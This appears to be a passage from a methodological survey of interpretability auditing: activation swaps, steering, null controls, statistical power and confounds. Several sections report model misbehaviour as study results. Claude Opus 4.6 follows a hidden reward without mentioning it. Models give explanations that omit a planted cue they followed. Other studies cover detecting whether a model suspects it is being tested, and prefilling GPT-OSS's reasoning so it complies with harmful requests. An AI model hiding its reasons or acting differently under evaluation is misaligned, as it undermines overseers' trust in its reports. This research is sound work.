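Swapping a whole activation transfers everything it contains, including information unrelated to the concept under test. If an auditor copies an activation from an English speaker's message into a run on a Russian speaker's message, the reply might change because the messages differ in topic or tone. One remedy is to use pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept under test. For GPT-2's name task, researchers can swap activations between sentences that are identical except for the order in which the two names first appear.

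### Swapping a single direction

Researchers can also swap only the component of the activation along the direction they think carries the concept. They project the source and base activations onto a unit vector v, which gives p_A and p_B, and replace the base activation h_B with h_B + (p_A − p_B)v. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns v by adjusting it to make the swaps produce the outputs that the proposed program predicts.

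In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that such a swap can succeed along a direction the model doesn't use. Consider an activation with two coordinates. The first is 1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but no later layer reads it. Later layers do read the second coordinate, but it is 0 for every input. The activations are therefore (1, 0) with the concept and (−1, 0) without it. Now swap from the first into the second along v = (1, 1)/√2:

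p_A − p_B = 1/√2 − (−1/√2) = √2

(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second coordinate has gone from 0 to 1, so the output can change. Swapping along the first coordinate alone would give (1, 0), which later layers can't distinguish from (−1, 0). Swapping along the second alone would do nothing, because both inputs have 0 there. Only the diagonal swap turns a difference in the first coordinate, which later layers ignore, into a change in the second, which affects the output. In a real network, the concept might normally reach the output by another route, so the new output could exactly match the prediction based on the reading even though the model never used the route this swap acts through.

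A transformer's MLP layers, the blocks that contain its neurons, have plenty of room for this. Each MLP layer in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity have no effect on later layers. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the name task to look for a direction that records which name came first. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task, and the residual stream, the running total to which every component adds its output. They then tested both directions on new names and sentence templates. "Preference removed" is the percentage reduction in the model's log-odds preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

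| What they swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its unread part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right answer, but swapping one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Removing the part of this direction that later layers can't read eliminated most of its effect. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect in a similar test that removed the part the main name-copying heads don't read. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding an effective direction there is hardly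 evidence that training stored the name order in that layer.

The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 XL, where swapping one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. The effect disappeared when the part of the direction that later computation doesn't use was removed, and swapping the whole MLP layer had little effect. This may explain why a popular method for editing facts in a model's weights also works in layers that don't seem to store those facts.

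### The dispute over the illusion

Makelov and colleagues call these results an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed DAS, disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that natural activations usually vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have an ignored component too.

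They illustrate this with a toy network from the original paper. It maps an input x to the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, which equals x. Both sides accept that the third number carries the signal. Swapping it from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1 changes the output to 5, as it should. But when Wu and colleagues remove the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output and swap along the rest, the output rises only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full change, so the test would reject the right direction.

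However, that 20% comes from not rescaling the direction. Wu and colleagues use what remains after the removal, (0, 0.4, 0.2), at its own length of about 0.45. Rescaled to length 1, as the formula for a swap requires, it changes the output to 5, the full effect. Rescaling therefore makes the apparent illusion smaller, although Wu and colleagues state that it would make it larger. Their doubts about the test still have some force, because the supposedly illusory diagonal direction also gives 5 once its remaining part is rescaled, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial here, since rotating the coordinates makes the two directions trade places.

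The evidence from real models matters more. Wu and colleagues treat an interchange accuracy of about 4% as finding nothing, and mention scores of around 85% in their own work on a larger model. They also warn that the share of preference removed can mislead. If the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, half of the preference is gone, but the model still gives the same answer. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 started with a strong preference, about 33 to 1. Removing 46.7% of it would leave about 6 to 1, a substantial change for one direction in one layer.

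Their objection to the Eiffel Tower experiment is more convincing. DAS learned each direction from a single pair of facts and was tested on the same pair, so it could succeed by finding any direction that produces the source's answer. Such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts. The objection doesn't apply to the name task, where the test sentences were new.

Much of the dispute concerns the word "illusion". Both groups found a strong direction for name order in the residual stream after layer 8, and neither accepts the MLP direction as the model's record of it. They would disagree about a direction that had high accuracy but depended heavily on its unread part. An auditor who found such a direction could claim that editing it changes the answer, but not that the model stores the name order there. The second claim would need more evidence, such as an effect from swapping the whole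 component. Even that test wouldn't be decisive, because a layer could contain two real signals that cancel out. Makelov and colleagues think this is possible but probably uncommon.

### Activations that the model never produces

The diagonal swap produced (0, 1), an activation that no input to the example network would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that interventions often produce such activations. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. They also tested three common methods, including DAS, on language models. In each case, the edited activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

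Steering is especially prone to this because it adds a direction to an activation, often at a strength the researcher chooses. Researchers often get the direction by subtracting the average activation for one class of inputs from the average for another. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which steering with such a direction gives the right result for the wrong reason. The network assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is above zero.

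- Natural activations for class A are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0).
- Natural activations for class B are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1).
- The difference between the averages, A minus B, is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

Adding the difference to the first class-B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network chooses class A. But the whole score comes from the third hidden unit, which is zero for all four natural activations, so the steering works through a part of the network that plays no role in recognising class A. Moving the edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural class-A activations brings the score back to zero. In an extended version of the network, the same edit leads to class A in one context and to a third class in another, so a test in only the first context would miss the side effect.

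An unnatural activation is harmless if whatever is unusual about it doesn't affect the computation in later layers. Grant and colleagues also reduced the problem by penalising DAS for edits that stray from natural activations with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made the edited activations more natural without lowering interchange accuracy. In artificial tasks, directions trained this way worked better on new classes. But Grant and colleagues have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they recommend reporting how far edits depart from natural activations and testing the edits in several contexts.

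### Steering with an edited explanation

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rhyme in Claude Opus 4.6's couplet by editing "rabbit" to "mouse" in the verbalizer's explanation. They rebuilt an activation from each version of the explanation and steered with the difference, Δ. The steered activation is h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖, where h is the original activation, so at α = 0.5 the added vector is half as long as h.

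The edit also changed "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" no longer appeared, but the steering succeeded only about half the time and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This confirms that a direction derived from the words about rabbits and mice can change the rhyme. It is weaker evidence that the model was planning to write "rabbit", because the edited explanation contained the word "mouse" and the added vector may simply have made that word more likely. The researchers didn't test the rest of the explanation, such as its claim that the text follows a joke template.

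They also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited explanation. This had no effect on Opus 4.6. On the older Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located the plan, the replacement consistently produced "mouse". The Opus result could mean that the plan lies mainly in another layer, is spread over several tokens, or is lost in the reconstruction. In each case, the evidence that this activation holds the plan is weaker for Opus than the steering result alone suggests.

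In a second experiment, the edit did not contain the expected answer. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but without the system prompt it always gave an odd one. The verbalizer's text described even numbers as rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five explanations of one token in the system prompt, averaged the resulting differences, and added the average to the activation at that token. Opus switched to odd numbers much more often than with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

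The edit didn't mention odd numbers as the desired answer, so it can't have worked just by promoting a word from the new text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the explanation captured a belief about the reward that influenced the model's choice. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker interpretation, in which the added vector acts like a new line in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. The state would then affect the choice, but instead of a belief it might be a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain output.

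Another, simpler explanation is that the edit merely erased the information about the reward instead of turning it into a penalty. The user asked for an odd number, so either change would have the same effect. The random vector shows that not every disturbance has this effect, but it doesn't rule out erasure. A better test would predict an answer that neither the user's request nor the original reward would favour. For example, the researchers could change the explanation to say that multiples of ten are rewarded and see whether the model starts to choose them.

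The result is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt, including the size of the reward, strongly affected how often Opus chose even numbers, and the researchers couldn't reproduce the set-up on Anthropic's public interface. The result is therefore best treated as a demonstration that this kind of test can work, not as evidence of how Opus usually handles rewards.

### Editing the input

Editing the input avoids unnatural activations, at least if the model might plausibly receive the new text. For instance, an early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka, and still did so when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "vodka" to "champagne". This fits the verbalizer's text, which had described the user as Russian before the word appeared. The edit shows that the model didn't need the word "vodka" to reply in Russian, but not which internal state was responsible,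 because changing a word can affect every later activation.

Edits to the input can also change more than the researcher intends. To check whether the verbalizer could detect when a model suspected it was being tested, the same researchers had Claude make the prompts in eleven evaluations more realistic. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The verbalizer's mentions of testing fell or stayed level in all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state that only tracks artificial wording or an exam format would respond the same way.

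This experiment also measured the verbalizer's text rather than the target model's behaviour, so it can show that the readings respond to the prompt, but not that the model acts on the state they describe. To test whether it does, an auditor could copy the activation from the realistic prompt into a run on the original prompt and check whether the model's behaviour also changes.

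## Calibrating the instrument with known answers and matched nulls

Suppose an auditor removes the "Russian speaker" direction from a model's activations and 43% of the replies switch to English. To judge whether that is a lot, the auditor needs to know how many replies would switch after removing a direction unrelated to Russian, and how many after removing one known to be related. Most measurements on a network are short calculations on lists of numbers, and they return a result whatever the lists contain. If the auditor picks the wrong position in the text, forgets a normalisation step or edits a layer past the point where the reply's language is determined, the program will still print a plausible percentage instead of an error.

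### Sentiment in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found places in its brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes, because the researchers had deliberately not corrected for testing so many places at once.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an early language model from Google, with random numbers in place of its trained weights. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and looked for activations that correlated with whether the review was positive. Many correlations passed the usual significance threshold, and a probe could predict sentiment to some extent. The researchers call this the easy case because correcting for the number of comparisons removes the effect.

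In the harder case, an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than a random network would produce. To test for this, they train a probe on the real model and record its accuracy. They then repeat the whole procedure on B copies of the model with random weights and count how many copies do at least as well:

p = (1 + number of copies that do at least as well) / (B + 1)

If 3 of 100 copies match the real model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Even 20 copies can give a p below 0.05, so the test needn't take much compute.

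Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the real BERT, but never significantly better than probes on copies with random weights. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random copies significantly only at the middle layers. A network with random weights still gives each word its own list of numbers, so a probe can learn that "wonderful" tends to appear in positive reviews. The other layers may therefore hold plenty of grammatical information, but the comparison provides no evidence that training added it.

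Some results pass the test. The same researchers predicted the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160M, a small open model, and from those of copies that kept its trained word embeddings but had random layers. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers lowered this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network the gap between trained and random layers was far too large to be due to chance.

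Explanations of sparse autoencoder features can also score about as well on a random model as on a trained one. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models and on copies with randomly redrawn weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, and the score measured how well the explanation helped a model recognise the words that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, and were further apart for the smallest models. A control that gave every word a new random embedding each time it appeared scored close to chance, so the score could detect a complete lack of structure.

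The trained and random models did differ on one measurement, the variety of words each feature responded to. In later layers, features in the trained models responded to a wider variety of words, while those in the random models mostly stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual score didn't reveal this difference. Heap and colleagues also acknowledge that an autoencoder on a random network may correctly describe the simple things the network does, like passing on which word it received.

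People do no better than language models at this. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an experiment in which annotators looked for patterns in the sentences that scored highest on individual coordinates of BERT's activations. They found a pattern in 80% of the sets, compared with 82% for random directions and 14% for randomly chosen sentences. Sentences that lie far along any direction probably have something in common, and a person can usually name it.

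Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the interpreter instead of the target model. They froze parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored about as well as fully trained ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), on finding single features that pick out a concept (0.69 against 0.72) and on editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). However, one of the three designs let each direction move, provided its cosine similarity to its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. A learned component could therefore reach 0.6 of the direction's length, so this design is not a strict random control. The results are good evidence that these scores aren't enough to validate an autoencoder's features, but they don't show that trained features are no better than random ones.

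### Positive controls

A random network shows what a measurement returns when there is nothing to find, and a positive control tests whether the measurement finds something known to be there.

The simplest test with known answers needs no network. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four autoencoder designs on them. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real data, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. With real activations, a researcher could measure the explained variance but not the recovery rate, because the true directions are unknown.

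*Everyone Was Right* (2026), a study of how language models represent words, tested its measure in a similar way over 252,000 runs. The measure gave a false alarm in fewer than 10% of runs in nearly all settings, and in 14% at worst. When the researchers planted an overlap between two parts of the representation, the measure detected it in 89% of runs at a realistic width. An auditor needs both figures because a measure that always reported an overlap would detect every planted one.

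Researchers can also build a whole network around a known algorithm. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer that runs it. These weights look nothing like those of a trained model, so *InterpBench* (2024) uses each Tracr network as a template for training a more natural one. Swapping activations in the new network must have the same effect as in the template, and the parts outside the intended circuit (the components that carry out the algorithm) must contribute nothing. The collection has 85 such networks, plus one that follows a simplified account of how GPT-2 does the name task. All of them pass every swap test on validation data.

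Such networks need checks of their own. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that 21 of the 30 networks it tried to add by the same method failed to reproduce the program they were supposed to implement. Skipping that check would have meant grading interpreters against programs the networks did not implement.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested language-model agents as interpreters on 84 of the InterpBench networks. In one network, for example, which computes what fraction of the letters so far are "x", one component marks each "x" and another averages the marks. The agents could inspect activations and run interventions, and had to explain 163 components. The best agent chose the right one of five role labels 79% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would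 have scored 44%. The agents' written descriptions did worse, averaging between 0.25 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. The stronger agents usually started from a sensible hypothesis but went wrong when testing it, because their plans were incomplete or their code crashed.

These figures come from small programs that count, sort or match. Nobody can write a program for sarcasm and compile it, so an interpreter that does well on these programs may still fail on the concepts an auditor cares about. Poor results are still a good reason not to rely on an interpreter.

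### When the score prefers the wrong explanation

Known circuits can also test the scores researchers use to choose between explanations. One common score, faithfulness, measures how closely the model's output probabilities match the original after every signal outside a proposed circuit is replaced. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took circuits from InterpBench and from published studies of language models, and made thousands of altered versions of the same size. For each pair of circuits, they checked whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also reproduced the model's answers better on new prompts.

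With the outside signals replaced by activations from other prompts, the score ranked the worse of two altered circuits higher in 0.7–16.3% of pairs, depending on the task. Replacing the signals with zeros was much less reliable. On a task where GPT-2 completes a range of years, such as "from 1732 to 17", the score with zeros ranked the worse circuit higher in 53% of pairs. On one InterpBench task, it ranked the worse circuit higher in 72% of comparisons between an altered circuit and the known correct one, and the circuit it ranked higher reproduced on average 61 percentage points fewer of the model's answers.

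Geng and colleagues blame the replacement signals, which give the remaining components inputs they wouldn't normally receive. They selected 100 cases in which the score had persistently led to the wrong choice, and restoring some of the original signals corrected 96 of them. Their own benchmark is also imperfect, because it too measures answers while the outside signals come from other prompts. Some of the milder disagreements may only reflect the difference between matching probabilities and matching answers, but that could hardly explain a gap of 61 points.

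Nobody knows the full algorithm of a large language model, so the best available positive control is an effect that other researchers have already measured. *MURANO* (2026), a software toolkit for such experiments, reproduces an earlier result on a "truth direction" in LLaMA-2-13B. Adding the direction to false statements covered 88% of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements, and subtracting it from true ones covered 98%. The original study found 85% and 97%. The close match is evidence that the toolkit extracts and applies directions correctly, though it can't confirm that the direction represents truth.

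### Choosing a matched null

A matched null repeats the real procedure with the concept under test removed or scrambled. The researcher chooses what to remove or scramble, and that choice determines what the comparison can show. Running the procedure on a network with random weights shows what training added. Shuffling the labels before fitting a probe shows how well the same fitting procedure does when there is nothing to learn. Adding a random vector of the same length to the activations shows whether any change of that size would have changed the output.

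A comparison with random directions overturned a result from Reblitz-Richardson's research on refusal. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along a direction for harmfulness had made 23% of its replies flip between refusing and complying, which looked like evidence that the model uses that direction. Reblitz-Richardson later repeated the test with 20 random directions of the same length. This time the harmfulness direction flipped no replies, while some of the random directions flipped more than 60%. In most cases the model had been close to the boundary between refusing and complying, so a random push was enough to flip the reply. The share of flipped replies was therefore a poor measure of whether the model uses the direction.

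Random directions also need to resemble the model's activations. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, so researchers often draw random directions with the same pattern of variation, which is called a covariance-matched null. This method can fail when one entry of the activation dominates the variance. In Qwen2.5-7B, a single entry accounted for 59% of the variance at the positions tested, so nearly every random direction pointed along it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the top 5% of these random directions scored above 0.92 for lying within a "moral" subspace, so no real direction could stand out from them.

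Dividing each entry by its standard deviation usually solves the problem, but it can flatten real structure. In one test, this remedy and another common one, removing the dominant entries, led to opposite conclusions about whether refusal was related to morality. When this happens, Reblitz-Richardson advises measuring somewhere else.

### A position where a low score proves nothing

The clearest of Reblitz-Richardson's six failures came from a test on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model. The test checked whether the direction that separates refusing from complying lies within a three-dimensional moral subspace, built from the differences between activations on contrasting moral texts. The score is the fraction of a direction's length that lies in the subspace. It ranges from 0, when the direction is perpendicular to the subspace, to 1, when it lies entirely inside.

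Reblitz-Richardson measured this at the last control token before the model's reply, where refusal appears to be determined. As a positive control, Reblitz-Richardson left out each known moral direction in turn and scored it against a subspace built from the others. These directions scored between 0.40 and 0.47, all below 0.557, the 95th percentile for random directions with matching covariance.

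At this token, the score could not identify even the moral directions, so a low score for any other direction is not evidence that it is unrelated to morality. A researcher who had skipped both controls might have missed this and concluded from a low score that refusal has nothing to do with morality.

The cause is that the activations at this token vary in only a few directions. The participation ratio estimates how many:

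PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

Here each λ is the variance along one of the main axes of the data. Four axes with a variance of 1 each give 16/4 = 4. If the variances are 10, 1, 1 and 1, the result is 169/103, or about 1.6, because one axis has most of the variance. At OLMo's control token the ratio was 14.7, although each activation contains thousands of numbers.

In a space with k equally used dimensions, a random direction typically has about √(3/k) of its length in a given three-dimensional subspace. With 3,000 dimensions that is about 0.03, so a score of 0.45 would be far above chance. With 14.7 dimensions it is 0.45, so the moral directions, which scored 0.45, did about as well as a typical random direction. Reblitz-Richardson describes them as falling below the random directions, but that compares them with the 95th percentile of the random scores.

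A low participation ratio is a reason to doubt the scores at a position, but it doesn't by itself make them unusable. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, also had a low participation ratio at its control token, but the moral directions scored 0.53 there, against 0.48 for the random ones. Whether a score can be used at a given position depends on whether the positive control beats the null there.

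| What went wrong | What it seemed to show | What gave it away | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The position was too narrow for the score to work | Refusal is unrelated to morality | Known moral directions didn't beat random ones | OLMo-3 |
| One entry dominates the activations at some positions | Every measurement on the model is suspect | The entry was harmless at the token that mattered | Llama-3.1 |
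| The random directions all lined up with such an entry | No direction stands out | Random directions scored close to the maximum | Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 |
| A calculation skipped a normalisation step | Components contribute three times too much | The parts added up to 3.05 times the whole | OLMo-3 |
| One side of a comparison had no room to move | Reasoning can only push towards refusal | Every trial on that side gave the same result | GPT-OSS |
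| The edit came after the model had decided | Llama locks in its refusals | The same edit worked at earlier layers | Llama-3.1, OLMo-3 |

All of this comes from one research programme and four models, and Reblitz-Richardson demonstrated each failure on only one or two of them. The list includes only the failures that someone noticed. In an earlier paper from the same programme, late layers appeared to be 7 to 15 times as fragile as early ones, but the ratio fell to about 2 after correcting for the scale of the activations. A fresh rereading after publication revealed the error. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that the written checks would have caught it, and nobody knows how many failures those checks miss.

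### Statistical power and room to move

When an intervention appears to change nothing, the result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a change. Statistical power is the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size when the effect is real. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to evaluating AI systems, describes the reverse calculation, in which the experimenter fixes the power and solves for the minimum detectable effect. This is the smallest difference the experiment can reliably distinguish from noise.

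Suppose an auditor edits an activation in n messages and records how much the probability of a Russian reply changes in each. If these changes have a standard deviation of s, the smallest average change that the auditor would detect 80% of the time, using the usual 5% threshold, is roughly:

2.8 × s / √n

With s = 0.5 and 25 messages, the detection limit is 0.28. If the edit lowered the probability by 0.10 on average, the auditor would probably miss it, and would need about 196 messages to have a good chance of detecting it. An edit could therefore have an effect that matters even if the auditor finds no significant effect in 25 messages. Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating the detection limit in the same sentence as any claim that nothing happened.

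Calling two effects different because only one passes the threshold is just as misleading. Reblitz-Richardson did this with two swaps in an early test on 11 pairs of prompts, and concluded that refusal depends on something outside the moral subspace. A direct comparison of the effects with 23 pairs led to a more modest conclusion, that swapping only the moral part of the activation changed refusal about a third as much as swapping the whole activation.

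More data won't help if the outcome is already close to its limit. When Reblitz-Richardson swapped harmful content into and out of prompts for Llama-3.1-8B, the effects on refusal were erratic and even changed sign. The same swap shifted the model's moral judgements consistently, which suggests that the intervention worked. The effects on refusal were erratic because the prompts were so harmful that the model already refused 83–100% of the time. A calculation from saved data showed that no realistic number of extra prompts would give a clear result, so there was no need to run them.

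A small test of GPT-OSS made its refusals look irreversible when they weren't. Reblitz-Richardson wrote the opening of the model's reasoning for it, sometimes presenting a request as harmful and sometimes as innocent. The harmful framing made the model refuse 7 of 7 harmless requests, but the innocent framing didn't make it comply with any of 7 harmful ones. The asymmetry score was 1.0, with a confidence interval of zero width because every trial on each side had come out the same. With only 7 trials, though, the true rate of compliance could have been as high as 40%. Stronger versions of the innocent framing later made the model comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests.

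### The layer at which the model has already decided

An edit may have no effect if it comes too late. For example, if a model settles on Russian by layer 14, changing layer 20's representation of the user's language may do nothing, even though the model used that information earlier.

Reblitz-Richardson nearly reported such an artifact as a difference between two models. The measure compared how far adding harmful content pushed a model towards refusing with how far removing it pushed the model back. A positive value meant adding had the larger effect. At layer 16, Llama scored +0.82 and OLMo −0.20, which made Llama's refusals look hard to undo once triggered.

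Repeating the edit at other layers changed the result. Removing harmful content had a consistent effect on Llama at layers 8, 12 and 14, but almost none at layer 16. Whether Llama would refuse was evidently settled by then, while OLMo's response could still change. At layer 12, where both models still responded to the edit, Llama's refusals no longer appeared locked. Llama scored −0.28 and OLMo −0.54, and the gap between them shrank from 1.03 to 0.26. Researchers comparing two models should therefore first find the layers at which each still responds to the edit, and report the layer along with the result.

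### A direction that survives one null and fails another

Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, applied several of these controls to the question of whether a model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer or is a plausible story the model made up afterwards.

The experiment plants a known cause by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question stating that an expert has chosen a particular option, which is always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate at which the model chose that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, two of these models mentioned the expert less than 2% of the time and the third about 6% of the time. The transcripts alone can't show whether a model's explanation depends on the cue, because it might depend on the cue without mentioning it.

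Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for the cue in the activations. For each question, one prompt named option X and another named a different wrong option, X′. Eftekharizadeh used the differences between the two activations to find a direction for every pair of options. In Llama-3.2-3B, these directions predicted the differences for new questions with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Eftekharizadeh then erased the direction from the activation at the last token before the answer and measured how the first word of the explanation changed. The effect Δ is a fraction of the change from rewriting the cue, so Δ = 1 would mean that the edit has the same effect as changing the expert's opinion in the prompt.

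What counts is the effect of the cue direction minus the effect of a null direction:

specificity = Δ(cue direction) − Δ(null direction)

Erasing the cue direction in Llama-3.2-3B gave Δ = 0.0028, only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue. This was still clearly above zero, and it exceeded the effect of random directions with matching covariance in all three repetitions. Many researchers would have stopped there and reported that the explanation uses the cue.

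For a second, stricter null, Eftekharizadeh scrambled the option labels separately for each question and fitted new directions by the same procedure. The scrambled directions reproduced 61–76% of the effect. At 70%, they account for about 0.0020 of the 0.0028, leaving 0.0008 for the identity of the cue. Eftekharizadeh had decided in advance that the null's share must be reliably below half, so the result failed.

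The same subtraction removed nearly all of another apparent effect. Copying activations from the run in which the model answered into the run in which it explained changed the explanation by 0.194 on the same kind of scale, and copying them from a run in which the expert had named a different option changed it by 0.189. Almost any activations from another run would have had this effect, whatever the cue said.

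### Checking the size of the edits

Erasing one unit direction from an activation can change it more than erasing another. The activation (2, 1, 3) has a component of 2 along (0.6, 0.8, 0) and 3 along (0, 0, 1), so erasing the second direction removes one and a half times as much. If the output also changes more, the size of the edit may be the only reason.

Eftekharizadeh measured how much each direction's edit erased. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled directions erased 0.83 to 1.04 times as much as the cue direction, so their large effect wasn't due to larger edits. The covariance-matched directions erased about 1.9 times as much and still had less effect.

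The audit mattered most for the one result that passed. In Llama-3.2-1B, a smaller model that Eftekharizadeh tested afterwards, replacing the cue component with its value from the other prompt had an effect of 0.00047, which exceeded the effects of both nulls in every repetition and met all the criteria. But the cue edits were roughly three times as large as the scrambled ones and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched ones, which could explain the difference. The design also changes two things at once, because switching the expert's answer from X to X′ makes the expert contradict the answer that the model has to explain instead of agreeing with it. Eftekharizadeh reports both problems alongside the pass and leaves the criteria unchanged.

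Results from the same model also show why the final test needs fresh data. On the questions Eftekharizadeh used to settle the design, erasing the cue direction had an effect of 0.0018, with an interval that excluded zero. On the final test questions, the effect was −0.0006, and the interval included zero.

### Why a failed test means "not established"

Eftekharizadeh allows the claim that the explanation uses the cue only if the result beats its null and the edits are comparable. A failure shows only that this intervention, at this position and strength, didn't establish the claim. The explanation may still depend on the cue through another layer, through several positions at once or in a form that a single direction can't capture.

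This caution is justified here for several reasons. Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where the cue was easiest to recover, which was layer 2 or 3. There, the model probably still holds something close to the literal words of the cue, and the explanation might depend on a later version of the same information. The scrambled null may also be too strict. Scrambling changes which option each difference belongs to, but the new directions are still combinations of real differences between cues. Erasing them could remove some information about the cue, which would make the null's effect larger than it should be. In the test that copied activations between runs, the margin of error allows for a real effect about 2% as large as that of changing the cue.

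To conclude that an explanation doesn't use the cue, rather than that its use is "not established", a researcher would need a positive control in the same place, an explanation that certainly does use the cue. Explanations that openly mention the expert would be a natural choice. Qwen3-8B produced them for about 6% of the questions, but Eftekharizadeh didn't analyse them separately. If the edit changed those explanations but had no detectable effect on the others, that would be some evidence that the others don't use the cue. If it changed neither group, the edit would more likely be at fault.

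## Separating the named concept from what correlates with it

Comparing a direction with random or scrambled ones tests whether its effect is larger than chance, but not whether the interpreter named it correctly. Removing a "Russian speaker" direction may switch far more replies to English than removing any random direction does, even if the direction represents something else that tends to accompany Russian-speaking users. To rule out such a correlate, an auditor has to think of it and then find cases where only one of the two, the correlate or the named concept, is present.

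### Listing rivals

The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that answered English messages in Russian gives a realistic example of two correlated concepts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found training data with translated prompts and untranslated replies. A model trained on this data could learn to recognise either Russian speakers or text translated from Russian, and both would lead it to the right reply. An auditor could separate the two by testing messages that Russian speakers wrote directly in English, and messages by native English speakers that had been translated into Russian and back. The state should respond to the Russian speakers' messages if it represents the user's first language, and to the back-translated messages if it represents translated text.

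The researchers did rule out two other explanations. They examined five transcripts in which the model switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish, and counted how often the verbalizer's text mentioned each language. The text mentioned the language of the coming reply well before the switch, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. If the state had represented only "some foreign language", or if the verbalizer tended to mention languages anyway, the counts wouldn't have matched the replies so closely.

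No procedure produces a complete list of rival interpretations. A good place to start is how the researchers collected their examples, because anything that differs between the groups they compared is a candidate, including length, punctuation, topic and author. It also helps to ask what else the examples have in common. Šekrst and Geld describe a state that is active whenever a prompt mentions Dallas, Houston or El Paso. It might stand for Texas, for just those three cities, or for large cities in the southern United States. A prompt about Marfa, a small Texan town, and one about Atlanta would be enough to tell these apart.

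Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping out the answers with a hoof. A commission of experts accepted the performance. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then had people ask Hans questions they couldn't answer themselves, and Hans failed. He had been reacting to small changes in the questioner's posture. Testing him on more sums would not have revealed this if the questioners still knew the answers.

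### Doctors and men

In the imaginary translation model that Lee and colleagues describe, the neuron behind masculine words in Spanish could detect either doctors or men, because the two always coincide in the training data. The data contain only two of the four possible combinations:

| English sentence | In the training data? | If the neuron detects doctors | If it detects men |
|---|---|---|---|
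| The doctor said he was tired | Yes | Active | Active |
| The nurse said she was tired | Yes | Inactive | Inactive |
| The nurse said he was tired | No | Inactive | Active |
| The doctor said she was tired | No | Active | Inactive |

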